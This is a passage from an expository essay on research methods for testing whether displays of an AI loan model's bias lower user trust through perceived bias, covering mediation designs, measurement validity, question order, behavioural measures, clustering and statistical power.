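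The *crossover encouragement design* has two rounds. In the second, everyone switches to the other display, and a random half are nudged by a message meant to return their perceived bias to its first-round level. For yes-or-no variables, this gives a single figure for the indirect effect rather than a range, but only for people who return to their earlier view if nudged and not otherwise. The design relies on consistency, no carry-over from the first round, and nobody moving against the nudge. The half without a message allow a partial check for carry-over, because their perceived bias should match that of people who saw the same display in the first round. A gap between rounds may reduce carry-over. Hainmueller and Hiscox left two weeks between two surveys on immigration and found little.

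### Holding the mediator fixed

An easier question is whether the display still lowers trust when everyone perceives the same amount of bias. The *controlled direct effect* answers this question. It is the effect of the treatment (the display) with the mediator (perceived bias) fixed at a chosen level. An experiment that sets the mediator can measure this effect without assuming anything about interactions.

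The difference between the total effect and the controlled direct effect is the *eliminated effect*, the part of the display's effect that disappears when perceived bias is fixed. It equals the indirect effect plus an interaction:

eliminated effect = indirect effect + (direct effect at the person's own level of perceived bias − direct effect at the fixed level)

The bar chart's total effect on Ana's trust is −20. If her perceived bias is fixed at the level the line graphs produce, the chart lowers her trust from 60 to 52, so the eliminated effect is −20 − (−8) = −12, which equals the indirect effect. If her perceived bias is fixed at the level the bar chart produces, the chart lowers her trust from 50 to 40. Its direct effect on her is larger at that level, so the eliminated effect is −20 − (−10) = −10.

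Because of the interaction alone, fixing perceived bias can eliminate an effect on trust that doesn't run through perceived bias. Suppose a cluttered chart lowers trust by annoying people, without changing anyone's perceived bias. If users stop minding the clutter once they hear that the model is fair, fixing perceived bias this way eliminates the chart's effect. Such an interaction occurred in an experiment where employers saw fictitious résumés with the same qualifications under black-sounding and white-sounding names. The racial gap in callbacks was larger for better-qualified applicants, so the controlled direct effect depended on the level at which the researchers fixed qualifications.

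Psychologists use this logic to test for mediation. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* reports an experiment that made people feel more or less deprived compared with others. It also led some people to believe that moving up economically is likely, led others to believe that it is unlikely, and left the rest with their own beliefs. The researchers predicted that deprivation would reduce efforts at self-improvement when people kept their own beliefs, and much less when the experiment "blocked" those beliefs by setting them. Such a result would fit mediation, but an interaction alone could also produce it.

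### Adding and removing parts of the display

*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes *implicit mediation analysis*, in which the researcher adds or removes features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others, instead of manipulating beliefs directly. The textbook *Bit by Bit* describes an experiment of this kind on household water use. Water-saving tips alone had no effect, so information about how to save water was evidently not enough to change behaviour. Tips plus an appeal to save water reduced use only in the short term, and adding a comparison with other households made the reduction last longer.

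For the loan model, the researcher could start with bars that have no numbers. One version then prints the value beside the bar for sex, and another prints it beside the bar for weekly hours. Both add a precise-looking number and teach the user something about the model, but only the number for sex should raise perceived bias much. If the number for sex lowers trust by six points and the number for hours lowers it by one, the remaining five points come from something particular to sex.

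A user may conclude that the model is inaccurate, rather than unfair, because they think sex has nothing to do with repaying a loan. To separate the two beliefs, the researcher could use a model with an input that is equally irrelevant but singles out no group, such as the weekday of the application. If printing the weekday lowers trust as much as printing the applicant's sex, users dislike irrelevant inputs in general.

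The research blog Data Colada describes using several manipulations that should affect the mediator to different degrees. If three versions of a display raise perceived bias by half a point, one point and two points, and trust falls by two, four and eight, any rival mechanism would have to increase in the same proportions to explain this pattern. Kalla and Broockman found that two of their placebo treatments changed supposed mediators without changing prejudice, so they doubted that those mediators explained the main effect.

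This evidence is less direct than a measured indirect effect. It also shares the causal chain's weakness, since the users who perceive more bias may not be the ones who lose trust. But the treatments are ordinary design choices, so a lender could use the results whatever the mechanism is.

### A worked study

A two-by-three study could combine several of these ideas, using the original biased loan model throughout. Software randomly assigns each participant to one of six arms. Half the participants see a display with a prominent bar for sex, and half see one with a bar that is easy to miss. Before the loan cases, a third of each group reads that an independent audit found the model biased against women, a third reads that the audit found it fair, and a third reads nothing about an audit. This is a parallel encouragement design, with the audit statements as the nudges.

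Suppose the study measures perceived bias from 0 to 10 and trust from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

| Audit statement | Perceived bias, muted display | Perceived bias, prominent display | Trust, muted display | Trust, prominent display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 6 | 55 | 45 |
| "Biased" | 8 | 8 | 41 | 38 |
| "Fair" | 2 | 2 | 62 | 59 |

Without a statement, the prominent bar raises perceived bias by two points and lowers trust by ten. With either statement, average perceived bias is the same for both displays, and the prominent bar lowers trust by three points. The controlled direct effect is therefore −3, and the eliminated effect is −10 − (−3) = −7. If there is no interaction, seven of the ten points of lost trust run through perceived bias.

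The statements also provide a separate estimate of the effect through perceived bias. When the statement changes from "fair" to "biased", perceived bias rises by six points and trust falls by 21, or 3.5 points of trust per point of perceived bias. The prominent bar raises perceived bias by two points, which should lower trust by 2 × 3.5 = 7 points.

The agreement between the two estimates is informative. Multiplying average effects, as the causal-chain approach does, gives the wrong answer when people differ. Subtracting the controlled direct effect avoids this error, provided the statements fix each person's perceived bias and there is no interaction. In the population with two halves, subtraction would give the correct +3, while multiplication gave −1. If the two estimates disagreed, the researcher would know that people differ in an important way or that another assumption has failed.

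In a real study, the statements might only halve the gap in perceived bias between the displays, from two points to one. The prominent bar would then lower trust by 6.5 points in the audit arms, and the eliminated effect would be −3.5, half what it would be if the statements had closed the gap. A small eliminated effect may therefore mean only that people did not believe the audit. The controlled direct effect could also differ between the two statements, say −9 with "biased" and −3 with "fair". The eliminated effect would then be −1 or −7, and the researcher should report both, because the study cannot separate the indirect effect from the interaction.

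The audit could also change trust in ways that have nothing to do with perceived bias:

- The existence of an audit may make the lender look responsible, whatever the auditor found.
- People may conclude that a model that failed an audit makes mistakes, or that one that passed is well built.
- Any mention of bias may tell participants what the study is about, and they may give bias more weight than they otherwise would.
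- A "fair" verdict next to a long bar for sex may look like a cover-up, which would lower trust in the lender and might even raise perceived bias.

A side effect that is equally large with both displays cancels out, because the controlled direct effect compares two displays with the same statement. If any audit raises trust by five points with both displays, the three-point difference between them remains. The apparent cover-up is more serious because it occurs mainly with the prominent bar and so does not fully cancel out.

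The main risk from beliefs about accuracy is that they distort the estimate of 3.5. If six of the 21 points arise because people take a failed audit as a sign that the model is poorly made, then each point of perceived bias lowers trust by 15 / 6 = 2.5 points, and the pathway accounts for five points rather than seven. But if people doubt the model's accuracy *because* they think it is biased, that doubt should be counted as part of the effect of perceived bias. Telling every participant the model's accuracy, and asking them about it afterwards, would help to distinguish these two cases. The arms with no statement could also mention an audit of something irrelevant, such as data security, so that everyone knows the lender allows audits.

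The "fair" statement is false for this model, so a researcher would have to either tell participants that afterwards or replace it with a true result from a fairness measure on which the model does well. The true statement would probably be weaker, and some participants might still find it misleading.

### Bias from a random number generator

Researchers can vary the bias that the display itself shows instead of adding a statement about bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the 2026 parole study, did this with invented charts whose values came from a random number generator. A red line showed how biased the AI was and against which group, and bars showed how much each input contributed. The researchers sorted the charts into low and high bias, starting with a threshold of 20% that they adjusted after pilot tests.

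Each of the 48 participants made 32 decisions with these charts, half with low displayed bias and half with high. The cases covered every combination of the candidate's sex, ethnicity and actual reoffending, the AI's advice, and the level of displayed bias. Displayed bias was therefore unrelated to everything else on the screen. This is very hard to achieve with real models, as the loan study's fairer model showed.

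Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Because the charts did not always change perceptions as intended, comparisons between low and high displayed bias would understate the effect on people who read them correctly.

The paper reports no such comparison, however, and the study did not measure trust or perceived bias on a scale. It compared advice with and without charts. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305). The small average difference could hide a large response. If people followed the AI more when the chart showed low bias and less when it showed high bias, the two changes would roughly cancel.

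The main evidence that the charts changed behaviour is that participants treated Black and white candidates more equally. For each person, the researchers took the gap between the shares of the two groups who were denied parole, ignoring its direction. But people made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice alone and 32 with advice and charts, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows. A participant who decided every case by flipping a coin would show nearly the same pattern:

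| Condition | Decisions | Average gap in the study (points) | Expected gap from coin flips (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| AI advice and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers. But the match is close enough that the fall in this gap is poor evidence that anyone responded to the displayed bias.

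The manipulation is still worth reusing. A study of the loan model could show each user randomly generated levels of bias, attribute each to a different model, and ask about perceived bias and trust each time. With 16 answers at each level, the researcher could estimate roughly how much each person's perceived bias rises and how much their trust falls. If trust fell mainly among people whose perceived bias had not changed, that would be evidence against the effect running through perceived bias, even if the averages were consistent with it.

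## Can perceived bias and trust be measured as two separate things?

Every design described so far needs separate scores for perceived bias and trust. If both scores mostly reflect how much a person approves of the model, anything that lowers approval will raise the perceived bias score and lower the trust score. The researcher will then report a pathway from perceived bias to trust, even though both sets of questions measured the same attitude.

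### The nine questions

These are the questions behind the two scores in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*:

| Score | Question or statement | What else could affect the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | How far they trust the model to decide a loan "for you" | Expecting to get the loan |
| Trust | How far they trust it to decide loans "for other people in general" | Thinking it treats some of them unfairly |
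| Trust | "I trust the data this model was trained on." | Suspecting that the data reflect past discrimination |
| Trust | "This model is accurate." | Thinking it wrongly refuses women |
| Trust | "Computer models can be trusted to make human decisions." | Opinions about computers in general |
| Perceived bias | "Do you think this model includes potentially discriminating factors?" | Noticing sex and age among the inputs |
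| Perceived bias | The model uses all the features it should | Noticing that credit history is missing |
| Perceived bias | The model uses no unnecessary features | Finding any input irrelevant |
| Perceived bias | "This model is fair." | General approval of the model |

In each case, the bias score rises by one point if the participant says yes to "discriminating factors" and by one point for each of the other three statements they disagree with. The total over seven cases ranges from 0 to 28.

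Two of the four bias items do not mention fairness. A user who thinks the model needs credit histories will disagree that it uses all the features it should. Over seven cases, those answers add seven points to her perceived bias score even if she never thinks about discrimination, and the average scores for the six displays were only 10.5 to 15.0. Doubts about missing information could instead explain lower trust, but this questionnaire counts them as perceived bias. The question about discriminating factors is about the model's inputs rather than its decisions, so a person could reasonably answer yes for the fairer model too.

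The wording of the items could by itself create a correlation between trust and perceived bias. Eight of the nine items are favourable to the model, so agreeing with them either raises trust or lowers perceived bias. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and they will get high trust scores and low bias scores regardless of what they think of the model. Wording half the items in each set so that agreement is unfavourable to the model would largely cancel this out.

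### How one opinion turns into a pathway

Suppose people have a single opinion of the model, G, and both questionnaires measure it with some noise:

- Trust = G + noise
- Perceived bias = −G + noise

Let G have a variance of 1 within each arm and each noise term a variance of 0.25. A new chart lowers G by 0.5, perhaps because it is ugly, so it raises perceived bias by 0.5 and lowers trust by 0.5. Within each arm, perceived bias has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance with trust of −1, so the regression gives b = −1 / 1.25 = −0.8. The estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4 out of a total of −0.5, and the researcher reports that perceived bias mediates 80% of the effect.

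The correlation between the two scores in this example is also −0.8, about what the loan study's published figures imply among people with equal comprehension. More careful measurement would make the false result look more convincing. If adding up several cases cut the noise variance to 0.05, the mediated share would rise to 95%. Randomly assigning audit statements would not solve this either, because reading about a failed audit would lower G, which would change both scores.

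### Do the answers form two groups?

In psychology, a *construct* is an attitude or belief that a set of questions is meant to measure. *Factor analysis* estimates how many constructs are needed to explain the correlations between answers. Exploratory factor analysis uses those correlations to group the questions, while confirmatory factor analysis compares how well groupings chosen in advance fit the data. It is best to use different people for each step, so that a chance pattern in the first sample is not mistaken for a real one. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) ran an exploratory analysis on answers from 455 people, then used another 479 to compare a three-factor model with a one-factor model. For the loan questionnaire, the comparison would be between a model with separate factors for perceived bias and trust and a model with one factor for both.

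Participants do not always draw the distinctions that researchers expect. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people who use chatbots for emotional support. It started with human likeness and two kinds of empathy as three constructs, but participants' answers did not separate them, and they became one. Perceived bias did remain separate from trust, which is encouraging. But the bias questions were much more specific than "This model is fair", covering, for example, prejudiced assumptions about the user's religion, gender or sexual orientation. The paper also cites a review of 15 studies of bias, none of which used a validated measure of how users experience it.

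Trust scales have had more scrutiny, and later testing did not support the original form of the most widely used one. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published this 12-statement scale in 2000 for automation in general. They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two correlated at about −0.95. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and automated cars that worked well or badly. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted better than a single factor, and a fit index, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.887 to 0.952. On another index, even the better model missed the researchers' own cut-off. The two factors divide exactly into favourable and unfavourable statements, so wording may partly explain the split. Kopka (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version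 (TAIGHA-S)*, also recommends reporting trust and distrust separately. A loan study that did so could check whether perceived bias is distinguishable from distrust, which seems a harder test than distinguishing it from trust.

Some trust scales include fairness or something close to it. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) lists the items of the 2000 scale, which include "The system has integrity" and a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome. Anyone who thinks the loan model harms women should agree with the second statement. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) treats benevolence and integrity as one of four components of trust. There are good reasons to define trust this broadly, but doing so means that perceived bias lowers trust partly by definition. To test the pathway, a researcher needs trust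 questions that someone who thinks the model is unfair could still answer favourably, such as whether it predicts repayment well.

### How much overlap is too much?

*Discriminant validity* means that two measures are distinct enough to count as measuring different constructs. A common check is the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, or HTMT. Here, it divides the average correlation between bias questions and trust questions by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each set. Suppose bias questions correlate with one another at 0.5, trust questions at 0.6, and bias questions with trust questions at 0.45, ignoring the sign. The ratio is 0.45 / √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.82. Researchers usually want it below 0.85 or 0.90.

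*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, reported a ratio of 0.871 between trust and how humanlike people found the system, which falls between these limits. The researchers also tested a model that forced the correlation between the two constructs to be exactly 1. It fit significantly worse, and they concluded that the constructs were distinct but closely related. That seems fair, but the test shows only that the correlation is not perfect, and two constructs that correlate at 0.87 share about three quarters of their variation.

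The loan study may also be close to the limit. Random error weakens an observed correlation, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' *reliabilities*, the share of each score's variation that is not random error. If both loan scores have a reliability of 0.9, the observed −0.8 becomes −0.8 / 0.9 = −0.89. If both have a reliability of 0.8, it becomes −1, which means the two scores measure the same thing. Kaufman and colleagues report neither reliabilities nor a factor analysis in the article, but they have shared their data, so anyone could run these checks. It would also be worth refitting the mediation model with only the least similar questions, such as "discriminating factors" for perceived bias and "accurate" for trust.

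A fairness measure can correlate more strongly with trust than with another fairness measure. In the pilot for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, procedural fairness correlated closely with trustworthiness but at only 0.47 with *informational fairness*, which concerns how well people are informed about a decision. The pilot was small, though.

### Changing one score and not the other

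Perceived bias and trust scores could correlate strongly because both measure a single attitude, or because perceiving bias greatly reduces trust. An experiment is more useful than correlations alone for telling these explanations apart. Some participants could read that the loan model is right 81% of the time and others that an otherwise identical model is right 65% of the time, with equal accuracy for men and women in both cases. This should change trust a lot and perceived bias very little. If perceived bias changes just as much, the bias questions are measuring general approval.

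In the loan study, people who expected a loan or a justified refusal perceived less bias. Whether a model would lend to a particular person has little bearing on whether it discriminates against women, so the bias score seems to reflect more than a judgement about discrimination.

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) found a separation between perceived bias and trust. They had 215 people take a job interview with a realistic AI avatar that matched or did not match their race and gender, and everyone then received the same scripted rejection. An avatar of a different race increased perceived ethnic bias, while trust was high in every group. But participants rated trust before the rejection, and fairness and bias only after it. Trust might have fallen if participants had rated it again after the rejection.

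### The order of the questions

Kaufman and colleagues asked about discriminating factors after every case, so anyone who overlooked the bar for sex in the first case had a reason to look for it in the second. They acknowledge that seeing gender among the inputs may already have primed people to perceive bias. Asking the question probably raises perceived bias with every display, but it could reduce the difference between displays if everyone who looks for bias finds it, or increase the difference if people can find bias only on a clear chart.

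Asking about trust first creates a different problem. People who have just said they trust a model may be reluctant to call it unfair. Their wish to be consistent then strengthens the correlation between the two scores.

*Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) reports a replication in which the order of the mediator and outcome questions affected the conclusions about mediation. This can happen even when the treatment's total effect is similar in both orders, so a researcher who checks only the total effect will miss it. Questions much earlier in a survey can also matter. In a climate survey, *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* found order effects from attitude questions on what people later said they would pay for policies. However, *Where to place sensitive questions* found that the placement of questions about discriminatory attitudes had inconsistent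 effects, and concluded that the measures were robust overall. I expect order to matter more in the loan study than in most surveys, because participants answered the same nine questions seven times.

There are three main remedies, and they solve different problems.

The easiest check is to randomise the order, so that half the participants answer the bias questions first and half answer the trust questions first. Comparing the two groups shows how much the results depend on the order, although randomising does not stop the first set of questions from influencing answers to the second. If each additional point of perceived bias is associated with 2.4 points less trust in one order and 1.2 points less in the other, reporting a single figure would be misleading.

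Another remedy is to omit the bias questions for a random part of each arm. If a clear chart lowers trust by six points among people who answer the bias questions but by only two among people who don't, most of the effect depends on being asked about bias. A lender's customers, who aren't asked, would react much less. But only the people who answer the bias questions can be used to study the mediator.

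Researchers can also measure the two at different times, for example by asking about bias straight away and about trust the next day. By then, people will have forgotten some of their answers, and any passing irritation with the survey will have faded. But some participants will not come back, the chart's effect may fade too, and a lasting dislike of the model will still affect both scores.

Questions about background attitudes, such as suspicion of algorithms, pose a similar dilemma. Asking before people see the chart may prime them, while asking afterwards lets the chart change their answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off and includes a design that randomises when people answer. Asking about the outcome itself beforehand may be less risky than it sounds. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior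 for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an influential finding that this does not bias treatment effects, and retests the approach on six classic political science experiments. A loan study could therefore measure people's trust in the model both before and after they see an explanation.

### What people do with the model

Two questionnaires share a format, so moods, habits of agreement and the wish to be consistent can affect both. Behaviour avoids much of this. One measure for numerical advice is the *weight of advice*:

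weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's recommendation − first estimate)

If someone first prices a flat at $1,000, sees a recommendation of $1,170 and settles on $1,085, they have moved halfway to the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 85 / 170 = 0.5. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* used this measure with 380 people. Explanations did not significantly change trust scores. One type of explanation increased the weight of advice by about 0.04, but only when the AI recommended a lower price. This is weak evidence that explanations affect behaviour, but it shows that a study's conclusion can depend on which measure the researcher picks.

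Stated trust and behaviour are related, but it is unclear how strongly. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for 18% of the variation. However, the correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions. Both results can be true only if average trust and average agreement differed greatly between conditions, so the overall correlation needs caution. It is also unsettled what the trust scale measures, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation but interprets the scale as a measure of "subjective reliance".

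People also follow advice for reasons other than trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) quotes a student who called AI "terrible at math", and also quotes the explanation "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Measuring only behaviour can also miss what people have noticed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, but their ratings still distinguished between them to some extent.

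Gaba and colleagues treated the choice between their fair and biased investment models as a sign of trust. But someone may pick the fair model on principle while fully trusting the biased one to make more money. The choice therefore combines trust with a preference for fairness, which a behavioural measure was supposed to separate.

### Something to lose

Miller argues that an experiment can measure trust only if participants have something at risk and know it, because trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what the machine does. On this view, relying on the machine requires no trust if nothing bad can happen. Participants in the loan study reported how much they thought they would trust the model, but they earned $12 an hour whatever they answered, and no model decided whether they got any money.

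Miller argues that small stakes can be enough, so researchers don't need to put someone's mortgage at risk, which no ethics board would allow. He cites experiments in which small bonuses changed people's decisions in online economic games, and he argues that losing points in a game is a reasonable stand-in for a low risk. In one of his own laboratory experiments, some participants set up a leaderboard, and people then asked if they could repeat the task without pay to improve their position. But he warns against assuming that people who trust a model with a few cents would trust it with something important.

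I find Miller's argument convincing for reliance on advice, provided the stake is large enough to notice. In the study of flat prices, participants were told that the best 10% would earn an extra $0.30, which is worth three cents to an average participant, though everyone received it in the end. The argument is less convincing as a reason to discard questionnaires, because applicants rarely choose which model judges them, and their opinion of it matters even if they cannot act on it.

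Offering participants bonuses could also help separate trust from perceived bias. They could earn a bonus for each correct prediction of an applicant's income, checked against the census data, and decide before seeing the model's output whether to make the prediction themselves or leave it to the model. Because the bonus depends only on accuracy, someone who considers the model sexist but competent should still use it. In a second task, each participant could receive an applicant's profile, with the sex chosen at random, and decide whether the model or a lottery determines a bonus. If a clearer chart made people avoid the model only when they had a woman's profile, self-interest would be the likely reason. If it also made them stop using the model for predictions, it would have led them to doubt the model's competence.

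## How many participants and cases does such a study need?

A study needs enough participants to detect changes in trust and perceived bias, however well its measures distinguish the two. The loan study's follow-up experiments had about 75 people per arm, and each person answered the same questions about seven cases. Which results are convincing depends on whether each arm is treated as having about 75 observations or about 525.

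### Seven answers from one person

Someone who distrusts the loan model in the first case will probably distrust it in the second, so their second answer adds less information than an answer from a new person would, though it still adds some. If each of the 75 participants gave the same answer in all seven cases, a researcher would learn no more from the 525 answers than from 75.

Statisticians call a set of related answers a *cluster*, and measure how alike they are with the *intracluster correlation*, ρ (a different quantity from the ρ in sensitivity analysis):

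ρ = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person)

The *design effect* then says how many times too large the raw count is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give a medical example in which four doctors each recruit 32 patients. With an intracluster correlation (ρ) of only 0.017, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.017 = 1.527, so the 128 patients provide as much information as 84 independent patients, and the chance of detecting the expected effect falls from 80% to 61%. Adding patients without adding doctors is inefficient, because restoring the 80% chance would take almost 320 patients with four doctors but only 160 with 16 doctors.

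Repeated measurements of one person are much more alike than measurements of different patients of the same doctor, which are only slightly alike. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* treats each child's 13 measurements as a cluster and reports a ρ of 0.57. A ρ of 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a person's opinions about a single model in a single sitting. One of the loan study's trust questions was about computer models in general, so most people's answers to it should barely have changed between cases.

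### What the reported p-values imply

For two arms of n independent observations each, the usual test statistic is t = d × √(n/2). The first follow-up experiment found that printed numbers raised perceived bias by d = 0.22:

| What counts as an observation | n per arm | t | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 75 | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| An answer, assumed independent | 525 | 3.56 | below 0.001 |
| An answer, with ρ = 0.5 | 131 | 1.78 | 0.08 |

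*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports p < 0.001, which fits only the count of 525. The tests most likely treated every answer as if it came from a different person.

The original comparison of six displays supports this reading. The highest and lowest average trust scores were more than half a standard deviation apart, but the overall p-value was 0.03, about what one score per person should give. With groups of the same size, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would be unlikely to produce p < 0.001 unless the unit of analysis had changed.

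This remains an inference. Kaufman and colleagues used Wilcoxon rank-sum tests, which compare the ranks of the scores rather than their means, so the t values are approximate. A rank test can also detect differences in the shape of two distributions whose means barely differ. That may explain why they found p < 0.01 for a comprehension difference of −0.07, when the formula gives p = 0.67 for 75 people and p = 0.26 for 525 answers. Rerunning the tests on the shared data with one score per person would settle the matter.

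Until then, the corrected p-values depend on how the researchers calculated d. If they used each person's total score, the 75-person row applies. If they used single answers, d understates the difference between people's averages, because averaging removes some noise. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998) calculates the variance of a cluster's average by dividing the variance within clusters by m, the number of measurements per cluster, and adding the variance between clusters. Here each person is a cluster of seven answers. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of a person's average is 0.5 + 0.5/7 = 0.57 of the original variance, so a d of 0.22 becomes 0.22/√0.57 = 0.29, and 75 people give the t of 1.78.

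| Effect | d | p, if d uses people's totals | p, if d uses single answers and ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed values: comprehension | 0.68 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Printed values: perceived bias | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Printed values: trust | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fairer model: perceived bias | −0.33 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| Fairer model: trust | 0.44 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Less noticeable bias: perceived bias | −0.27 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
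| Less noticeable bias: trust | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The gain in comprehension is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only the fairer model clearly changed both perceived bias and trust, but that experiment also changed who got the loans. The display that made the same bias less noticeable gave the cleanest comparison, but its effect on trust could be due to chance.

All three experiments came out in the predicted direction, which adds a little evidence for an effect. Perceived bias and trust are so strongly correlated that when one rises by chance, the other usually falls, so each experiment provides roughly one independent result, not two. If there were no effect, all three would still come out in the predicted direction about one time in eight.

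### Enough people for the total effect

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.22 with 80% power takes about 325 people per arm. With 75 per arm, the power is only about 27%. A significant result from a small study also often overestimates the effect. With 75 people per arm, a difference has to reach about d = 0.32 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.22, every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 45% too large.

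Kaufman and colleagues carried out a power analysis on preliminary data from 50 people and estimated that 35 to 68 participants per display would give 90% power for individual survey questions. In a comparison of two groups, samples of that size can reliably detect differences of roughly 0.55 to 0.8 standard deviations. Differences that large were plausible between LIME and Anchors, for example, but the follow-up experiments made subtler changes.

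Giving each person more cases reduces the number of people required, up to a point. If the effect on single answers is 0.22 and ρ is 0.5, the requirement falls from 325 people per arm with one case each to 186 with seven. It cannot fall below 163, however many cases each person answers, because more answers from the same people don't average out the differences between them.

### Enough people for the indirect effect

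An indirect effect is the product of two estimates, either of which may be too noisy. *Sample Size Requirements for Simple and Complex Mediation Models* used simulated data to find the smallest adequate samples. With a small effect on each path (a standardised coefficient of 0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation), a study needs 560 to 680 people, depending on the test. With medium effects (0.36), it needs 80 to 100. The paper also reviewed psychology articles, in which the median sample for the simplest model was 242.

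With two equal arms, a d of 0.22 is equivalent to a standardised path of only 0.11. Correcting for measurement error raises the minimum sample size further. With three good questions per variable, the minimum for small effects rises from 560 to 960.

Tests of indirect effects are also very conservative when both paths are weak. One common test requires each path to be significant at the 5% level. If neither path exists, both will pass by chance only about 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Simulations in *Improving the Power to Detect Indirect Effects in Mediation Analysis* (2021) found a rate of 0.3%. However, the test also misses many small effects.

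Detecting the indirect effect often takes more people than detecting the total effect. In an example on the University of Oregon page *Power to Detect "Mediation"*, with every path at 0.1, the total effect needs 766 people and the indirect effect 1,111. But O'Rourke (2013) identified situations in which a mediation test is more powerful. If the whole effect runs through the mediator and both paths are 0.14, the total effect is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02. Detecting it would take about 20,000 people, while 560 are enough to detect the indirect effect.

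That extra power depends on sequential ignorability. In the loan study, perceived bias and trust are so closely related that almost any sample large enough to detect the display's effect on perceived bias would also produce a significant indirect effect, whether or not that effect is real.

*Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis* (Cui, Yang and Yang, 2026) explains why a calculation for the total effect can mislead when the mediator is a yes-or-no variable. In the earlier example, 60 in 100 users perceived bias with the bar chart and 30 in 100 with the line graphs. To estimate how many users would trust the model if they saw the bar chart but perceived bias only as often as the line-graph group, the method reweights the bar-chart group. Each user who perceived bias counts half (30/60), and each of the others counts 1.75 times (70/40). The estimate is the same 60%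 as before, but the uneven weights multiply its variance by about 1.375. The 100 users therefore provide about as much information as 73 equally weighted users, before allowing for any link between the weights and trust.

Experiments that set perceived bias directly rely less on assumptions but need far more people. The six-arm audit study subtracts one difference between displays from another, so its estimate includes the noise in both. Suppose the prominent bar lowers trust by 0.22 standard deviations, and 70% of that effect disappears when the audit statements hold perceived bias constant. With equal arms, detecting the part that disappears takes about 1,000 people per arm, or 6,000 in all. Making each arm without a statement twice as large as each arm with one reduces the total to about 5,300.

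### Bootstrap intervals and mixed models

The indirect effect is the product of two estimates and does not follow a symmetrical bell curve, so the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" can be wrong. A *bootstrap* does not assume a bell curve. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the participants, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the indirect effect, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. McGill University's *Mediation Analysis* recommends this percentile version over "bias-corrected" ones, which can produce too many false positives.

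When each participant judges several cases, the bootstrap must resample participants, keeping each person's seven answers together. Resampling single answers would treat them as independent, which is the same mistake as before. Bootstrapping also can't correct the bias from an unmeasured suspicion of algorithms, because it measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, and this bias is in every sample.

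A *mixed model* uses all the answers but allows for the fact that some share a person or a case. For person i and case j:

trust = β₀ + βTᵢ + uᵢ + wⱼ + sⱼTᵢ + eᵢⱼ

T is 1 for one display and 0 for the other, and β is the display's average effect. The term u is how trusting the person is in general, w is how much the case raises or lowers trust, s is how much the display's effect in that case differs from the average, and e is what remains. The model estimates how much each term varies, so researchers don't have to guess ρ. In *Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2018) used simulations to find the sample sizes needed for 80% power in mediation with repeated measures under different within-person correlations.

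Mixed models can also test whether the same person trusts the AI less in cases where she perceives more bias than she usually does. This is a stricter test than checking whether people who perceive more bias trust the AI less, because a lasting suspicion of algorithms affects all of a person's answers equally and so cannot create the relationship. Something about a particular case still could, such as a refusal that looks like an obvious mistake. The loan study's mediation analysis added up each person's seven answers, which discards the differences between cases that this test needs.

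### Seven applicants and one model

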